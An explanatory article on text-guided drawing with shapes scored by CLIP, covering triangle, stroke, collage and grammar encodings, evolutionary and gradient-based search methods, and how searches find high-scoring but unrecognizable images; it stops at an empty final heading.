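# Drawing with strokes and shapes to satisfy CLIP: encodings, search methods, exploits and guards

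## Drawings made of shapes and a model that scores them against text

In text-guided drawing with shapes, a program places a limited number of simple elements, such as brushstrokes, triangles or pieces cut from photographs, on a blank canvas. A neural network then scores how well the canvas matches a written prompt. The program changes the elements to raise the score, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The network is usually CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021 and which, like the program, is not trained to draw.

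Within months of CLIP's release, artists and researchers were using it to guide drawings made of strokes and shapes. The method can produce striking abstract pictures from very few shapes. A persistent problem is that CLIP's score can rise without the picture getting any better.

### From numbers to pixels

A photograph file stores a colour for every pixel, while a vector drawing stores a list of shapes, called primitives, each with a position, a size and a colour. *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity* (Tian and Ha, 2021) uses one of the simplest primitives, a flat transparent triangle. Ten numbers describe each triangle: two coordinates for each of its three corners, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, and one, called alpha, for how opaque it is. A drawing of fifty triangles therefore has 500 numbers, and the program can change only these. Other programs draw with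 curves, image patches or the output of a small grammar, but they also produce the picture from a list of adjustable numbers.

CLIP takes pixels as its input, so something has to turn the list into an image. This step is rendering. For each pixel, the renderer works out which triangles cover it. It then goes through them from back to front and mixes each one's colour into what is already there:

new colour = alpha × triangle colour + (1 − alpha) × old colour

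Tian and Ha cap alpha at 0.1 so that triangles in front do not hide those behind. One black triangle at that alpha lowers a white pixel's brightness from 1 to 0.9, a second lowers it to 0.81, and it takes seven to bring it below one half. Dark areas therefore appear only where many triangles overlap.

### How CLIP compares a picture with a sentence

CLIP consists of two networks, called encoders. One turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a vector of the same length. A program can therefore compare the two vectors as directions in a shared space. After training, the vector for a photograph of a dog should point in a direction more similar to the vector for "a photo of a dog" than to the vector for a sentence about a tax form.

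Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders on 400 million images from the internet, using the text that already accompanied each image instead of labels made for the purpose. To cover a wide range of subjects, they looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms and took up to 20,000 pairs for each term.

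The encoders are trained to match pictures with their texts. In each round they process a batch of 32,768 pictures and their 32,768 texts, which gives more than a billion possible pairings, of which only 32,768 are real. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of all the others. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, describes the task as picking out the text that came with a given image, but the training error also counts the reverse task, from text to image. This kind of training is called contrastive because it compares real pairs with wrong ones.

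Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. Even after they adopted a much simpler text model, switching from predicting words to matching whole texts made learning about four times as efficient, measured by how well the model recognized everyday object categories.

CLIP is trained to match images with captions, so its encoders only have to tell one caption's picture from another's. They can use anything in the image that helps, whether or not a person would count it as part of the depiction. The resulting abilities are uneven. OpenAI found that CLIP had learned to read text in images but did only slightly better than random guessing at counting objects.

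### The score and how to read it

The standard comparison between the two vectors is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and ignores their lengths. For a picture vector p and a text vector t it is

score = (p · t) / (|p| × |t|)

The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In principle, the score ranges from −1, for opposite directions, to 1, for the same direction.

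Suppose the prompt's vector is (1, 2, 2) and the picture's is (2, −1, 2). Their dot product is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4. Both vectors have length 3, since their squared entries sum to 9, so the score is 4/(3 × 3), or about 0.44. If a change to the triangles moves the picture's vector to (2, 1, 2), the dot product rises to 8 and the score to 8/9, or about 0.89. Some papers, including Tian and Ha's, call this score "cosine distance", although a distance normally falls as the match improves.

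CLIP scores on ordinary material are far below 0.89. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) graded image captions using a common version of CLIP with vectors of 512 numbers. They never observed a negative score, and scores generally ranged from roughly 0 to 0.4, so 0.3 is an ordinary good match and 0.4 is high.

The matching game helps explain the low ceiling, because it rewards the lead that a right caption has over wrong ones. During training, the model multiplies every cosine by a learned factor, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, before turning the results into probabilities. At a factor of 100, a right caption at 0.3 beats a single wrong one at 0.1 by odds of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million to one. Against 32,767 such wrong captions together, the odds are still almost 15,000 to one, so pushing the right pair's cosine towards 1 would gain almost nothing. *Cross the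 Gap* (2025) describes how image and text vectors remain in measurably separate regions of the shared space after training, and how the separation grows as the factor rises. This probably also keeps the cosines low.

Published CLIP scores are not always directly comparable, because authors scale the cosine differently. Hessel and colleagues multiply it by 2.5, to stretch it over the range from 0 to 1, and set negative values to zero. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) notes that papers which do this report values around 0.75, while those that leave the cosine unscaled report about 0.3. Others keep the factor that multiplies the cosine during training. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports a mean of 30.48 for COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.30 if the factor was 100. All these figures are for ordinary images with captions, and the range may be somewhat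 different for other versions of CLIP or for drawings made of triangles.

On ordinary material like this, the score agrees fairly well with people's judgments. Hessel and colleagues compared it with 17,000 expert ratings of captions for photographs. It followed the ratings more closely than earlier automatic measures did, even though those measures used human-written captions for reference and CLIP used only the image. In another test, one phrase in a correct caption was changed to something wrong, such as "motorcycle" to "bicycle". CLIP gave the true caption the higher score 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The score also did well on clip art, which is relevant here because drawings aren't photographs either.

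### The loop

With a renderer and a score, the whole method fits into a few steps:

1. Encode the prompt as a vector. This happens once, since the prompt stays the same.
2. Start with a set of shapes, usually placed at random.
3. Render the shapes as pixels.
4. Encode the image and compute its score against the prompt.
5. Adjust the shapes' numbers to raise the score, and return to step 3.

A program can adjust the numbers that define the shapes in two main ways. It can try random variations and move towards those that score better, or it can calculate from the score how each number should change. Tian and Ha used the first method. With 50 triangles, they found 2,000 rounds enough for prompts as different as "Human", "Walt Disney Land" and a full sentence about Google's headquarters. Four runs of the same prompt produced four clearly different pictures, which they count as an advantage because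 an artist can pick one.

Nothing in the loop measures likeness. Step 5 uses only the score, so if a smear of colour in one corner raises the score more than a better-placed roof would, the smear stays. The agreement with human judgement that Hessel and colleagues found is limited reassurance, because they tested images that nobody had made in order to score well. A search may go through thousands of candidate pictures and keep whatever scores highest, which makes it good at finding cases where the score doesn't match likeness. An exploit is a change that raises the score without making the picture depict what the prompt describes.

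### Copying a painting, then pleasing a classifier

The loop is older than CLIP, and in its earlier forms the gap between score and likeness was smaller or absent.

In December 2008 the programmer Roger Alsing wrote a program to reproduce the *Mona Lisa* with 50 semi-transparent polygons. His own account, Asynkron Systems' *Genetic Programming* (2008), explains that the program repeatedly copied the current list of polygons, changed the copy slightly, rendered it, and kept it if it looked more like the painting than the previous version did. According to the Asynkron Systems *Genetic Programming* FAQ (2008), the program measured the difference between the painting and the rendered image by summing the squared differences in red, green and blue over every pixel, so a lower total was better. The polygons had a varying number of corners, though similar programs used only triangles. Boing Boing's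 *Genetic Programming* (2008) reports that the published picture took 904,314 repetitions. Alsing put the running time at about three hours on a laptop and called the program a fun toy.

This score is hard to exploit. It reaches its best value, zero, only when every pixel matches the painting's. The total can be low even if the mouth is badly drawn, because the mouth takes up few pixels, but the program can score well only by producing a copy of the *Mona Lisa*. This also means that the user must already have the picture.

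Tom White, an artist at Victoria University of Wellington, worked without a target picture in *Shared Visual Abstractions* (2019). He scored drawings with image classifiers, networks trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large image collection. His program randomly varied the placement and thickness of strokes and the colour of the ink to find drawings that a group of six classifiers would assign strongly to one category, such as "cello" or "starfish". White then printed the drawings in ink and tested photographs of the prints.

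The print for "tick", the parasite, scored very high with all six classifiers and with seven others that were not used to make it. One of those seven gave the print a higher "tick" score than any of the 50 real tick photographs in ImageNet's validation set. This is absurd as a measure of likeness, since a few strokes of ink do not resemble a tick more than a photograph does. White interprets the result as an example of how cartoonists amplify a subject by simplifying it, and he has some evidence from people. He showed twelve students pairs of drawings from four categories and asked them to choose the right word from a list of four. All twelve got every one right. But picking from four words, among them "chicken" and "tripod", is far easier than naming a drawing without help. *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art* (2019) calls the prints "barely-recognizable abstractions" and points out that the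 classifiers had learned only to tell photographs of one thing from photographs of another. A drawing can supply the cues for that and leave out most of the object. The same essay includes a picture whose strokes White optimized to trigger a pornography filter.

White's method still needed a classifier for each subject. Standard classifiers cover 1,000 categories. For a drawing of an eye, he collected more than a thousand photographs of eyes and trained new networks on them.

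### Any sentence as a target

CLIP made that work unnecessary, because its text encoder turns any short text into a vector that can serve directly as the target. OpenAI released the model's code and trained weights on 5 January 2021. ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a history of the art scene that followed, reports that people discovered within a day that CLIP could steer existing image generators towards a caption. The first well-known program of this kind, The Big Sleep, appeared within weeks. It searched the inputs of a generator called BigGAN for one that produced a picture CLIP would score highly against the user's words.

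Programs that draw with shapes keep the scoring and replace the generator with a renderer. Tian and Ha suspect that the part that makes the image, the "painter", determines the style, since systems that share a CLIP model produce very different-looking art. The painter probably also affects how far a search can stray from recognizable images. A generator trained on photographs tends to return photograph-like images, whereas fifty triangles can be arranged in any way, including many that depict nothing.

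The freedom in the prompt also makes the result harder to check. Alsing could compare his polygons with the painting, and White could compare his tick with 50 photographs of ticks. "Self", one of Tian and Ha's prompts, has no reference picture, so the only test besides CLIP's score is whether a person looking at the drawing thinks it fits.

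## What the search can draw: strokes, polygons, collages and visual grammars

A drawing program can only produce pictures that its list of numbers can describe. These numbers could be pixel colours, but in most of the programs below they are the positions, sizes and colours of shapes, or the settings of a small system that generates shapes.

The encoding is this choice of numbers and the rule that turns them into a picture. In a direct encoding, each number describes one shape or pixel. In an indirect encoding, the numbers describe a process, such as a grammar or a neural network, that produces the shapes. The encoding affects a drawing's style, and some researchers also credit it with keeping drawings recognizable.

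### Transparent triangles, flat and in space

Tian and Ha describe each triangle with ten numbers. The search can change every corner, colour and alpha value, but not the number of triangles. They treat that number as an upper limit, because a triangle whose alpha has fallen to zero stays in the list but is invisible.

Alpha is capped at 0.1, so a drawing of only ten triangles cannot contain a solid black area. Even where all ten overlap, 35 per cent of the background shows through, and it takes 22 overlapping triangles to bring that below 10 per cent. A small dark detail such as the pupil of an eye needs a stack of triangles with nearly matching edges. The background is random noise, which Tian and Ha use when scoring the triangles to represent uncertainty about the bare canvas.

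*Evolving Three Dimension (3D) Abstract Art* (Tian, 2023) moves the triangles into 3D space, inside a cube. Each triangle takes 13 numbers: three coordinates for each corner, plus red, green, blue and alpha. A renderer traces rays of light through the triangles, treating each as a mixture of glass and matt coloured material in proportions set by alpha. Several virtual cameras photograph the cube from different sides, and the program averages the scores of their images.

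A triangle that improves one view usually appears in the others too, so the same numbers have to work for several pictures. Different views can have different prompts. In one example, Tian scored two of four views against "Walt Disney World" and the other two against "an annoyed cat", and the search found a single arrangement of triangles that looked different from different sides.

### Strokes and simpler shapes

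Frans, Soros and Witkowski, in *CLIPDraw* (2022), used brushstrokes in the form of Bézier curves. A Bézier curve is a smooth line defined by a few control points. It starts at the first point and ends at the last, while the points between pull it towards them. With three control points P₀, P₁ and P₂, the position at a fraction t of the way along is

(1 − t)² P₀ + 2t(1 − t) P₁ + t² P₂

With control points (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 0), the curve is at (1, 1) when t = ½, so it rises half as high as the middle control point.

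Each CLIPDraw stroke has three to five control points, a thickness, and four numbers for red, green, blue and alpha. Each point has two coordinates, so a stroke takes 11 to 15 numbers. The program scatters the strokes at random over a white canvas, then adjusts everything except the number of strokes and control points. Frans and colleagues describe no cap on opacity, so one stroke can make a solid dark line where Tian and Ha's method would need many triangles.

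Mathur, Marjit and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPDraw++*, consider Bézier curves too general because most of the forms they can take are useless in a sketch. Their program draws with straight lines, semicircles and circles, which have two, three and four control points respectively. It adjusts the points' coordinates and each shape's opacity but keeps colour and line width constant, so a line has five free numbers, a semicircle seven and a circle nine.

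Mathur and colleagues' program moves the circle's four control points separately, which gives it eight adjustable numbers, so the result need not be an ellipse. They describe the finished sketch as a set of linear transformations of the three shapes, but this overstates the restriction, because a linear transformation followed by a shift has only six adjustable numbers and can turn a circle only into an ellipse. They call the circle the most flexible of the three shapes and report that the program used circles for intricate structures such as trees.

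### Cut-outs

A collage program takes its shapes from existing pictures. For Mirowski, Banarse and colleagues (2022), in *CLIP-CLOP*, an artist first prepares a set of image patches, such as photographs of animals with the background removed. The program can then change nine numbers for each patch:

- six for its geometry: horizontal and vertical position, rotation, scale, squeeze and shear (a slant along the horizontal axis);
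- three for its colour, which multiply the red, green and blue already in the patch.

Paper collages are opaque, but the program has to calculate how each number should change to raise the score. A patch hidden behind another has no effect on the picture, so the calculation gives no direction in which to move it. Mirowski and colleagues tried three ways around this. In "transparency" mode the program adds the colours of all the patches, which can turn crowded areas nearly white. "Masked transparency" prevents this by dividing each sum by the total coverage of the patches at that pixel. In "opacity" mode each patch gets a tenth number, its order, which sets how strongly it counts where patches overlap. A patch with a high order dominates the others without always hiding them completely.

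The patches supply texture that the search would otherwise have to build. Mirowski and colleagues gave several programs the prompt "Alan Turing in stained glass". CLIPDraw combined many of its 1,000 strokes to imitate the texture of glass, while their own program used the shading already in 100 animal patches or 200 pieces of broken plate. The patches don't have to be related to the subject. The same program made bulls out of leaves and faces out of fruit.

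### Counting the free numbers

The table compares the direct encodings with a picture in which the search can change every pixel. CLIP's usual input is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel.

| Source | Element | Numbers per element | Example | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and Ha | Transparent triangle | 10 | 50 triangles | 500 |
| Tian | Triangle in space | 13 | 100 triangles | 1,300 |
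| Frans and colleagues | Bézier stroke | 11 to 15 | 256 strokes | 2,816 to 3,840 |
| Mathur and colleagues | Line, semicircle or circle | 5, 7 or 9 | 32 of each | 672 |
| Mirowski and colleagues | Image patch | 9 or 10 | 100 patches | 900 or 1,000 |
| Frans and colleagues | Pixel | 3 | 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 |

The pixel picture has about 300 times as many free numbers as the drawing of 50 triangles. The number of free numbers measures how much the search can change, not how much detail the picture contains. A collage of 100 photographs has fewer than half as many free numbers as the 256 strokes, but it can show fur, feathers and shadows because they are already in the photographs the artist supplied.

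Shape-based encodings also let the program redraw the finished picture at a larger size. Mirowski and colleagues run the search on smaller copies of their patches, then apply the transformations it finds to the full-size originals.

### Grammars that generate strokes

In all these encodings every stroke has its own numbers, so a flock of twenty birds needs twenty times as many numbers as one bird. Fernando, Eslami and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, avoided this by having the search adjust a system that produces strokes. They scored most of their pictures with a model similar to CLIP, trained on a different large collection of captioned images.

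The simpler version of their system has one level. The search keeps a string of vectors, initially 10 to 100, each containing ten numbers. Each vector produces one stroke, made of a series of lines. Two of the ten numbers set the stroke's origin, one sets how many lines it has, one selects the network that draws it, and one makes the paint opaque or transparent. The other five have no assigned meaning but influence what the network draws.

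The networks are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which produce a sequence step by step and carry forward information from earlier steps. At each step, the selected LSTM outputs 16 numbers for one line, including its colour, its thickness and the positions of its two ends relative to the stroke's origin. The search adjusts both the weights of the LSTMs and the string of vectors.

The full version, which Fernando and colleagues call a visual grammar, adds a level above this one:

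1. A top-level vector stands for an object, such as a bird.
2. An LSTM turns it into a series of intermediate vectors, one for each stroke of the object.
3. A lower-level LSTM turns each intermediate vector into straight lines or Bézier curves.

The top-level vector contains a position for the whole object, and each intermediate vector contains a position for its own stroke. Another number determines which of the two positions the stroke uses. The system can therefore specify what to draw separately from where to draw it, and the search can move a whole object without shifting each line individually.

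Suppose a bird takes three strokes. In CLIPDraw, twenty birds need 60 strokes and at least 660 numbers, and the search has to find the shape of a bird twenty times. In the grammar, the LSTMs' weights encode how to draw a bird, and twenty top-level vectors of ten numbers each can reuse this in twenty places. Vectors that select the same LSTM and have similar remaining entries should produce similar birds, with small differences that add some variety. Changing the LSTM's weights can alter all twenty birds, and adding one vector can add a whole bird.

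Fernando and colleagues found the grammar effective for the prompt "a flock of birds", though they support this with the picture itself, not a measured comparison with a direct encoding. Tian and Ha agree that the grammar handles complex spatial patterns well, and describe their own triangles as a much simpler alternative for a minimalist style. The grammar's advantage is that one change can affect many strokes in a coordinated way. It does not necessarily have fewer free parameters than a direct encoding, since the weights of its LSTMs count too.

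Numbers that affect much of the picture can also hinder the search. When Fernando and colleagues let the search choose a background colour, it often got stuck on a poor picture. They suggest that one colour quickly took over the candidates, leaving too little variety for further progress, and they made the option less likely to arise.

Another indirect encoding, the compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), uses no strokes. It is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns a colour, and the program runs it once for every pixel. If the network passes the horizontal coordinate through a bell-shaped function, the left and right halves of the picture can mirror each other. A sine function gives a repeating pattern in the same way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares this with biological development, which reuses genetic information to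 build symmetrical body parts such as arms.

*NeuralSVG* (2025) returns to shapes, but represents the drawing with a network instead of a plain list. Its drawings scored higher on CLIP than those of two other programs, VectorFusion and SVGDreamer, when all three used the same number of shapes. The other two matched it when they used 64 and 256 shapes. The three programs differ in more than their encodings, so the comparison does not show how much of NeuralSVG's advantage at equal shape counts came from the network.

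### An informal ranking

Fernando and colleagues tried a range of encodings early in their project and found smooth closed Bézier shapes very effective when combined with flood fill, which spreads a colour outwards from a chosen point until it meets a boundary. Coloured geometric shapes and tangram-like pieces on a grid worked less well. Single pixels were worst because the search turned them into adversarial images, which score highly but do not look like the subject to a person.

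This is a report of experience, unsupported by scores or judgements from viewers. It also mixes two standards. Fernando and colleagues define a good encoding as one that lets the search reach a high score quickly, but they rank pixels last because the high scores were misleading. They may also have tested the encodings under different conditions, since they introduced random distortions of the picture to limit the problem with pixels and used them for every encoding they tried afterwards.

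Geometric shapes may also have ranked in the middle because of the search algorithm. Tian and Ha used a more efficient evolutionary method and got varied, often recognizable pictures from plain triangles in a few thousand rounds, while Fernando and colleagues used 100,000 pairwise contests.

### Does the encoding keep drawings recognizable?

Frans and colleagues explain why strokes might do better than pixels. Strokes can make only a small part of all possible images, and they have to capture large features such as outlines, with little room for fine texture. If misleading pictures depend mainly on fine texture, a high-scoring picture made of strokes is more likely to be recognizable. On this view the encoding acts as a prior, favouring some kinds of picture before the program scores any.

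Simple arithmetic confirms that 50 triangles can produce only a tiny share of all possible images. If each number describing a triangle can take 256 values, as each colour value in an ordinary image file can, 50 triangles can produce at most about 10¹²⁰⁴ different pictures, while there are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ possible images of 224 by 224 pixels. But 10¹²⁰⁴ is still far more than any search can examine, and most of those pictures are scattered triangles that depict nothing, so this small share can still include many misleading images.

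The claim about large features is weaker. Tian and Ha describe no minimum size for their triangles, and big triangles can create small details where they overlap. Two triangles can cross at up to six points, so 50 triangles can divide the canvas into more than 7,000 areas. On a 224 by 224 canvas, which has 50,176 pixels, these areas would average about seven pixels each. Their colours cannot vary independently, since the same 500 numbers determine them all. The opacity cap also keeps contrast across a single edge low.

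Low contrast offers limited protection. In *Art-Attack*, Williams and Li (2022) laid faint transparent shapes over small photographs and caused image classifiers to mislabel them, even though no colour value changed by more than 5 per cent of its range. This shows that ordinary circles and triangles can mislead a network, but it is not direct evidence about drawings on a blank canvas, because the shapes were added to existing photographs and the classifiers were much simpler than CLIP.

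Frans and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running the CLIPDraw loop on pixels with everything else unchanged, including the random distortions. They report that the pixel version made interesting textures but "fails to compose colors and shapes", whereas the strokes gave recognizable doodles. That supports their argument, but they judged the results themselves and picked most of the paper's example images to illustrate particular behaviours.

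CLIPDraw scored higher than the pixel method on five of seven prompts, tied on one and scored slightly lower on one. But five prompts have the same pixel score, 0.385, and the same margin of error, and in the tie the pixel score and margin are identical to CLIPDraw's. Such repetition is unlikely in real measurements and suggests a copying error, so these scores add little evidence.

Mathur and colleagues provide some evidence that a narrower set of strokes helps further. When they put Bézier curves into their own program without changing the rest, the sketches were messier and had lower CLIP scores. They conjecture that curves need more strokes because they lack a built-in preference for simple geometry, and they support this with example sketches.

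When Frans and colleagues kept the strokes and switched off the random distortions, the drawings scored highly during the search but looked like nonsense to people. Their comparison of strokes with pixels therefore shows at most that strokes help when combined with random distortions.

Older work on classifiers gives another reason not to equate structure with recognizability. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved pictures that a classifier would confidently assign to ImageNet's 1,000 categories. They used a direct encoding, in which the search changed three numbers for each pixel of a 256 by 256 image, and an indirect one, in which it changed a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN).

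The direct encoding produced images like television static. After 20,000 generations the classifier's median confidence in them was 21.59 per cent, although images for 45 categories reached at least 99 per cent. The CPPNs, a structured encoding, produced bold, regular patterns and made high-scoring images easier to find. Median confidence reached 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations. A person who did not know the intended category would not have recognized it in either kind of image.

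The CPPN images did contain some features of their subjects. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white, so a viewer who knew the category could often see what had raised the score. CPPNs could also produce recognizable pictures. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had evolved CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked, and both people and the classifier could recognize some of the results. When Nguyen and colleagues selected images by the classifier's confidence instead, they mostly got misleading patterns.

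## How the shapes are adjusted: evolution and gradient descent

An encoding determines which pictures a program can draw, and the search method determines which of those it produces. Evolutionary methods try random changes to the shapes, while gradient descent uses CLIP and the renderer to calculate how to adjust the numbers that define them. The methods differ in how much computation they need, what kinds of change they can make and how the finished drawing looks. Evolution might also produce fewer misleading pictures because it gets less information from CLIP, but the evidence for this is limited.

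### Contests between two drawings

In *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, Fernando and colleagues use one of the simplest evolutionary methods, the binary tournament. Their program starts with a population of random candidates, each holding all the numbers for one drawing. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose two candidates and render them.
2. Score both pictures against the prompt.
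3. Overwrite the lower-scoring candidate with a copy of the other.
4. Mutate the copy by changing some of its numbers at random.

A run has 100,000 of these contests, so it scores about 200,000 pictures. A candidate replaces its rival whether it wins by 0.001 or 0.1.

The program draws its mutations from a mixture of a Gaussian distribution, which gives mostly modest changes, and a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally gives a very large one. A mutation can also add or remove lines, strokes or whole objects, so drawings can become simpler or more complex during a run. Many contests run in parallel, and smaller drawings finish sooner, so they enter more contests and leave more copies than larger drawings with the same score.

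A successful candidate can take over the population quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that one of 100 candidates has a feature that always wins. Each contest between a candidate with the feature and one without it adds a copy of the feature. Such contests are rare at first, since only 2 per cent of random pairs include the original carrier, but on average every candidate has the feature after about 510 contests, roughly half a per cent of a run. The copies also inherit everything else about the first carrier, so the other 99 drawings disappear, along with any good strokes they had.

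Such a takeover could explain why searches that chose their own background colour so often got stuck. For an underwater scene, an early candidate with a blue background could beat drawings with better-placed strokes but an orange background, and its descendants would then fill the population. Fernando and colleagues had a similar problem when they began with a random search and kept only its best candidates. This didn't help because there are only a few easy ways to score well at the beginning, such as using curves instead of lines, so the selected candidates had too much in common.

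### Estimating a slope from mirrored pairs

In a tournament, a losing drawing provides no information except that it lost. Tian and Ha's method, PGPE (policy gradients with parameter-based exploration), also uses the low scores, as evidence of which changes to avoid. Sehnke, Osendorfer and colleagues developed PGPE in *Parameter-exploring Policy Gradients* (2010) to train controllers for tasks such as balancing a pole or keeping a simulated robot upright. It needs only a list of numbers and a score, so it works equally well on the numbers that describe triangles.

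PGPE keeps one current drawing instead of a lasting population. For each number in the drawing it stores a current value, μ, and a spread, σ, which sets the typical size of the random changes. In each round it makes new variations in mirrored pairs. It draws a random change ε for each number, then renders one picture with every ε added and another with every ε subtracted. If the two pictures score r⁺ and r⁻, the pair contributes this update to μ:

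change in μ = α × ε × (r⁺ − r⁻) / 2

Here α is a step size. If the score has a constant slope g, the difference r⁺ − r⁻ is 2εg, and the pair contributes αε²g to the update. Since ε² is never negative, the update moves toward a higher score whether ε was positive or negative.

For example, suppose one triangle corner is currently at horizontal position 0.40, measured as a fraction of the canvas width. In the first pair, ε is 0.10. The picture scores 0.270 with the corner at 0.50 and 0.250 with it at 0.30, so the pair contributes 0.10 × 0.020/2 = 0.001, leaving out α for now. In the second pair, ε is −0.05. The picture scores 0.256 with the corner at 0.35 and 0.264 with it at 0.45, so the pair contributes −0.05 × (−0.008)/2 = 0.0002. The average of the two contributions is 0.0006, which is positive, so the corner should move right.

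Sehnke and colleagues also tried comparing a single variation's score with a running average of earlier scores. This can mislead when the scores are very uneven, and mirrored pairs gave faster and better results. In a ship-steering task, two independent samples did worse than a mirrored pair, so the benefit there did not come simply from using two samples.

PGPE also widens the spread for a number if pairs with unusually large changes to that number score above average, and narrows the spread if they score below average. In the example both pairs average 0.260, so the spread stays the same.

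A real drawing of 50 triangles has 500 numbers, and PGPE changes all of them at once. Each pair still gives only one difference in score, which the formula applies to every number in proportion to its own ε. Some pairs therefore push a corner that had no effect on the score one way, and others push it the opposite way. The program must average over many pairs and rounds for these errors to cancel, which is the main disadvantage of not calculating the slopes directly.

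### From an estimated slope to a step

The average in the example, 0.0006, gives a direction, but its size depends on the scale of the scores. CLIP scores often differ by only a few hundredths, while a score based on pixel differences can have a completely different range. Toklu, Liskowski and Srivastava (2020), in *ClipUp*, remove this dependence with an optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into steps. For each round ClipUp does the following:

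1. Rescale the whole estimated gradient to a fixed length, α.
2. Add it to 0.9 times the previous step, so that the search builds up momentum.
3. If the result is longer than a maximum, v, shorten it to v without changing its direction.

By default α is half of v. Suppose v is 0.01 and, for simplicity, the corner's position is the only number in the drawing. The first step is then 0.005, which moves the corner from 0.40 to 0.405. If the next estimate points the same way, the second step is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.0095, and the corner reaches 0.4145. A third step in the same direction would be 0.01355, but ClipUp cuts it to the full speed of 0.01. When the estimates point in different directions, their contributions largely cancel, which is useful because random cropping makes the score vary even when the drawing hasn't changed.

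Toklu and colleagues tested ClipUp on control tasks, not on pictures. It did about as well as Adam, the more common optimizer, on two simulated walking tasks. Unlike Adam, it did not need new settings when they rescaled the rewards. They also replaced the raw scores with evenly spaced ranks before estimating the gradient, so one exceptional score could not dominate the estimate.

### Why the cost of CMA-ES grows faster

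CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a well-known alternative to PGPE, and Tian and Ha write that people generally consider it the better performer. It has the advantage of learning which numbers should change together. To slide a triangle to the right without altering its shape, a program has to raise three horizontal coordinates by the same amount. PGPE draws a separate random change for each coordinate, so nearly all of its variations distort the triangle as well as moving it. CMA-ES can learn the link between the three coordinates and produce more variations that move them together.

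To do this, it stores one value for each number and one for each pair of numbers, or n(n + 1)/2 values for n numbers. PGPE stores only 2n values, a current value and a spread for each number.

| Drawing | Free numbers | Values PGPE stores | Values in CMA-ES's matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 triangles | 500 | 1,000 | 125,250 |
| 200 triangles | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,001,000 |

Four times as many triangles means four times as much work for PGPE's update and about sixteen times as much for CMA-ES. Sehnke and colleagues left covariance adaptation out of their experiments for this reason, since their largest controller had more than 1,000 parameters. Rendering a picture and encoding it with CLIP take the same time under either method, so for a small drawing CMA-ES's slower update may hardly matter.

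### Gradient descent through the renderer

CLIPDraw calculates the slopes that PGPE has to estimate. Frans and colleagues begin with 256 randomly placed strokes and repeat these steps 250 times:

1. Render the strokes as pixels.
2. Make eight copies of the picture and distort each one at random.
3. Score the copies against the prompt and combine the scores.
4. Work backwards from the scores to find how each stroke's numbers affect them.
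5. Change all the numbers slightly in the direction that raises the scores.

The fourth step uses the chain rule. For one coordinate x of one control point, and for a picture in shades of grey, it is

slope of score in x = sum over all pixels of (slope of score in the pixel × slope of the pixel in x)

The first factor comes from CLIP, which is a neural network. A neural network is a long series of simple operations, and software can work backwards through them to calculate the effect of each input. The second factor comes from the renderer and is harder to obtain. An ordinary renderer may decide a pixel's colour by checking whether the pixel's centre lies inside a shape. If the shape's edge moves a tiny distance, most pixels do not change and the few that do jump abruptly to another colour, so neither kind of pixel gives a useful slope.

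A differentiable renderer can avoid this by calculating how much of each pixel the shape covers. Suppose a black stroke covers 40 per cent of a white pixel, giving it a brightness of 0.6. If the stroke's edge moves by a tenth of a pixel, it covers 50 per cent and the brightness falls to 0.5, so brightness changes at a rate of −1 per pixel of movement. If the slope of CLIP's score with respect to that pixel's brightness is −0.002, meaning that a darker pixel would raise the score, the pixel contributes −0.002 × −1 = 0.002 in favour of the move. The program adds up these contributions along the edge and does the same for every other number that defines the drawing.

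One backward pass gives the slope for each of the roughly 3,000 numbers that describe 256 strokes. Frans and colleagues score 2,000 distorted copies in a run, which takes one or two minutes on the graphics processor of Colab, Google's online notebook service. Fernando and colleagues score about a hundred times as many pictures. They use a different encoding and scorer, so the comparison doesn't measure how much more efficient gradients are, but one would expect a large difference when each scored picture gives a slope for every number.

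Gradient descent needs CLIP's weights, and every operation between the shapes and the score must have a useful derivative. Flood fill, which worked well for Fernando and colleagues, does not have one, because moving the starting point changes nothing until it crosses a boundary, and then a whole region changes colour at once. Gradients also describe only the effects of small changes, so the program can use them to bend a stroke or make it fainter, but not to decide whether the drawing needs another stroke.

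### Evolving the choice of patches

Collages run into this last limit. Gradient descent can move a photograph of a fish left or make it redder, but it can't replace it with a photograph of a leaf that would work better, because there is no gradual path from one to the other. Mirowski and colleagues therefore combine gradient descent with evolution. Their program adjusts a population of 2 to 10 collages by gradient descent. After every 100 steps, it compares two collages chosen at random and overwrites the lower-scoring one with a mutated copy of the other. The mutation can swap one patch for another or add a little random noise to the patches' positions and colours.

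Evolution makes the abrupt changes, and the next 100 gradient steps fit the new patch into place. This division of work is sensible, because without those steps a promising patch in a bad position might lose its first contest. But a contest tests a swap only indirectly. The winning collage may score higher because of the new patch, a better arrangement of the old ones or a luckier start. With only two collages, each contest also replaces half the population. Mirowski and colleagues treat the evolutionary step as optional and show finished collages, but they don't measure what the step adds.

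### Comparisons on the same triangles

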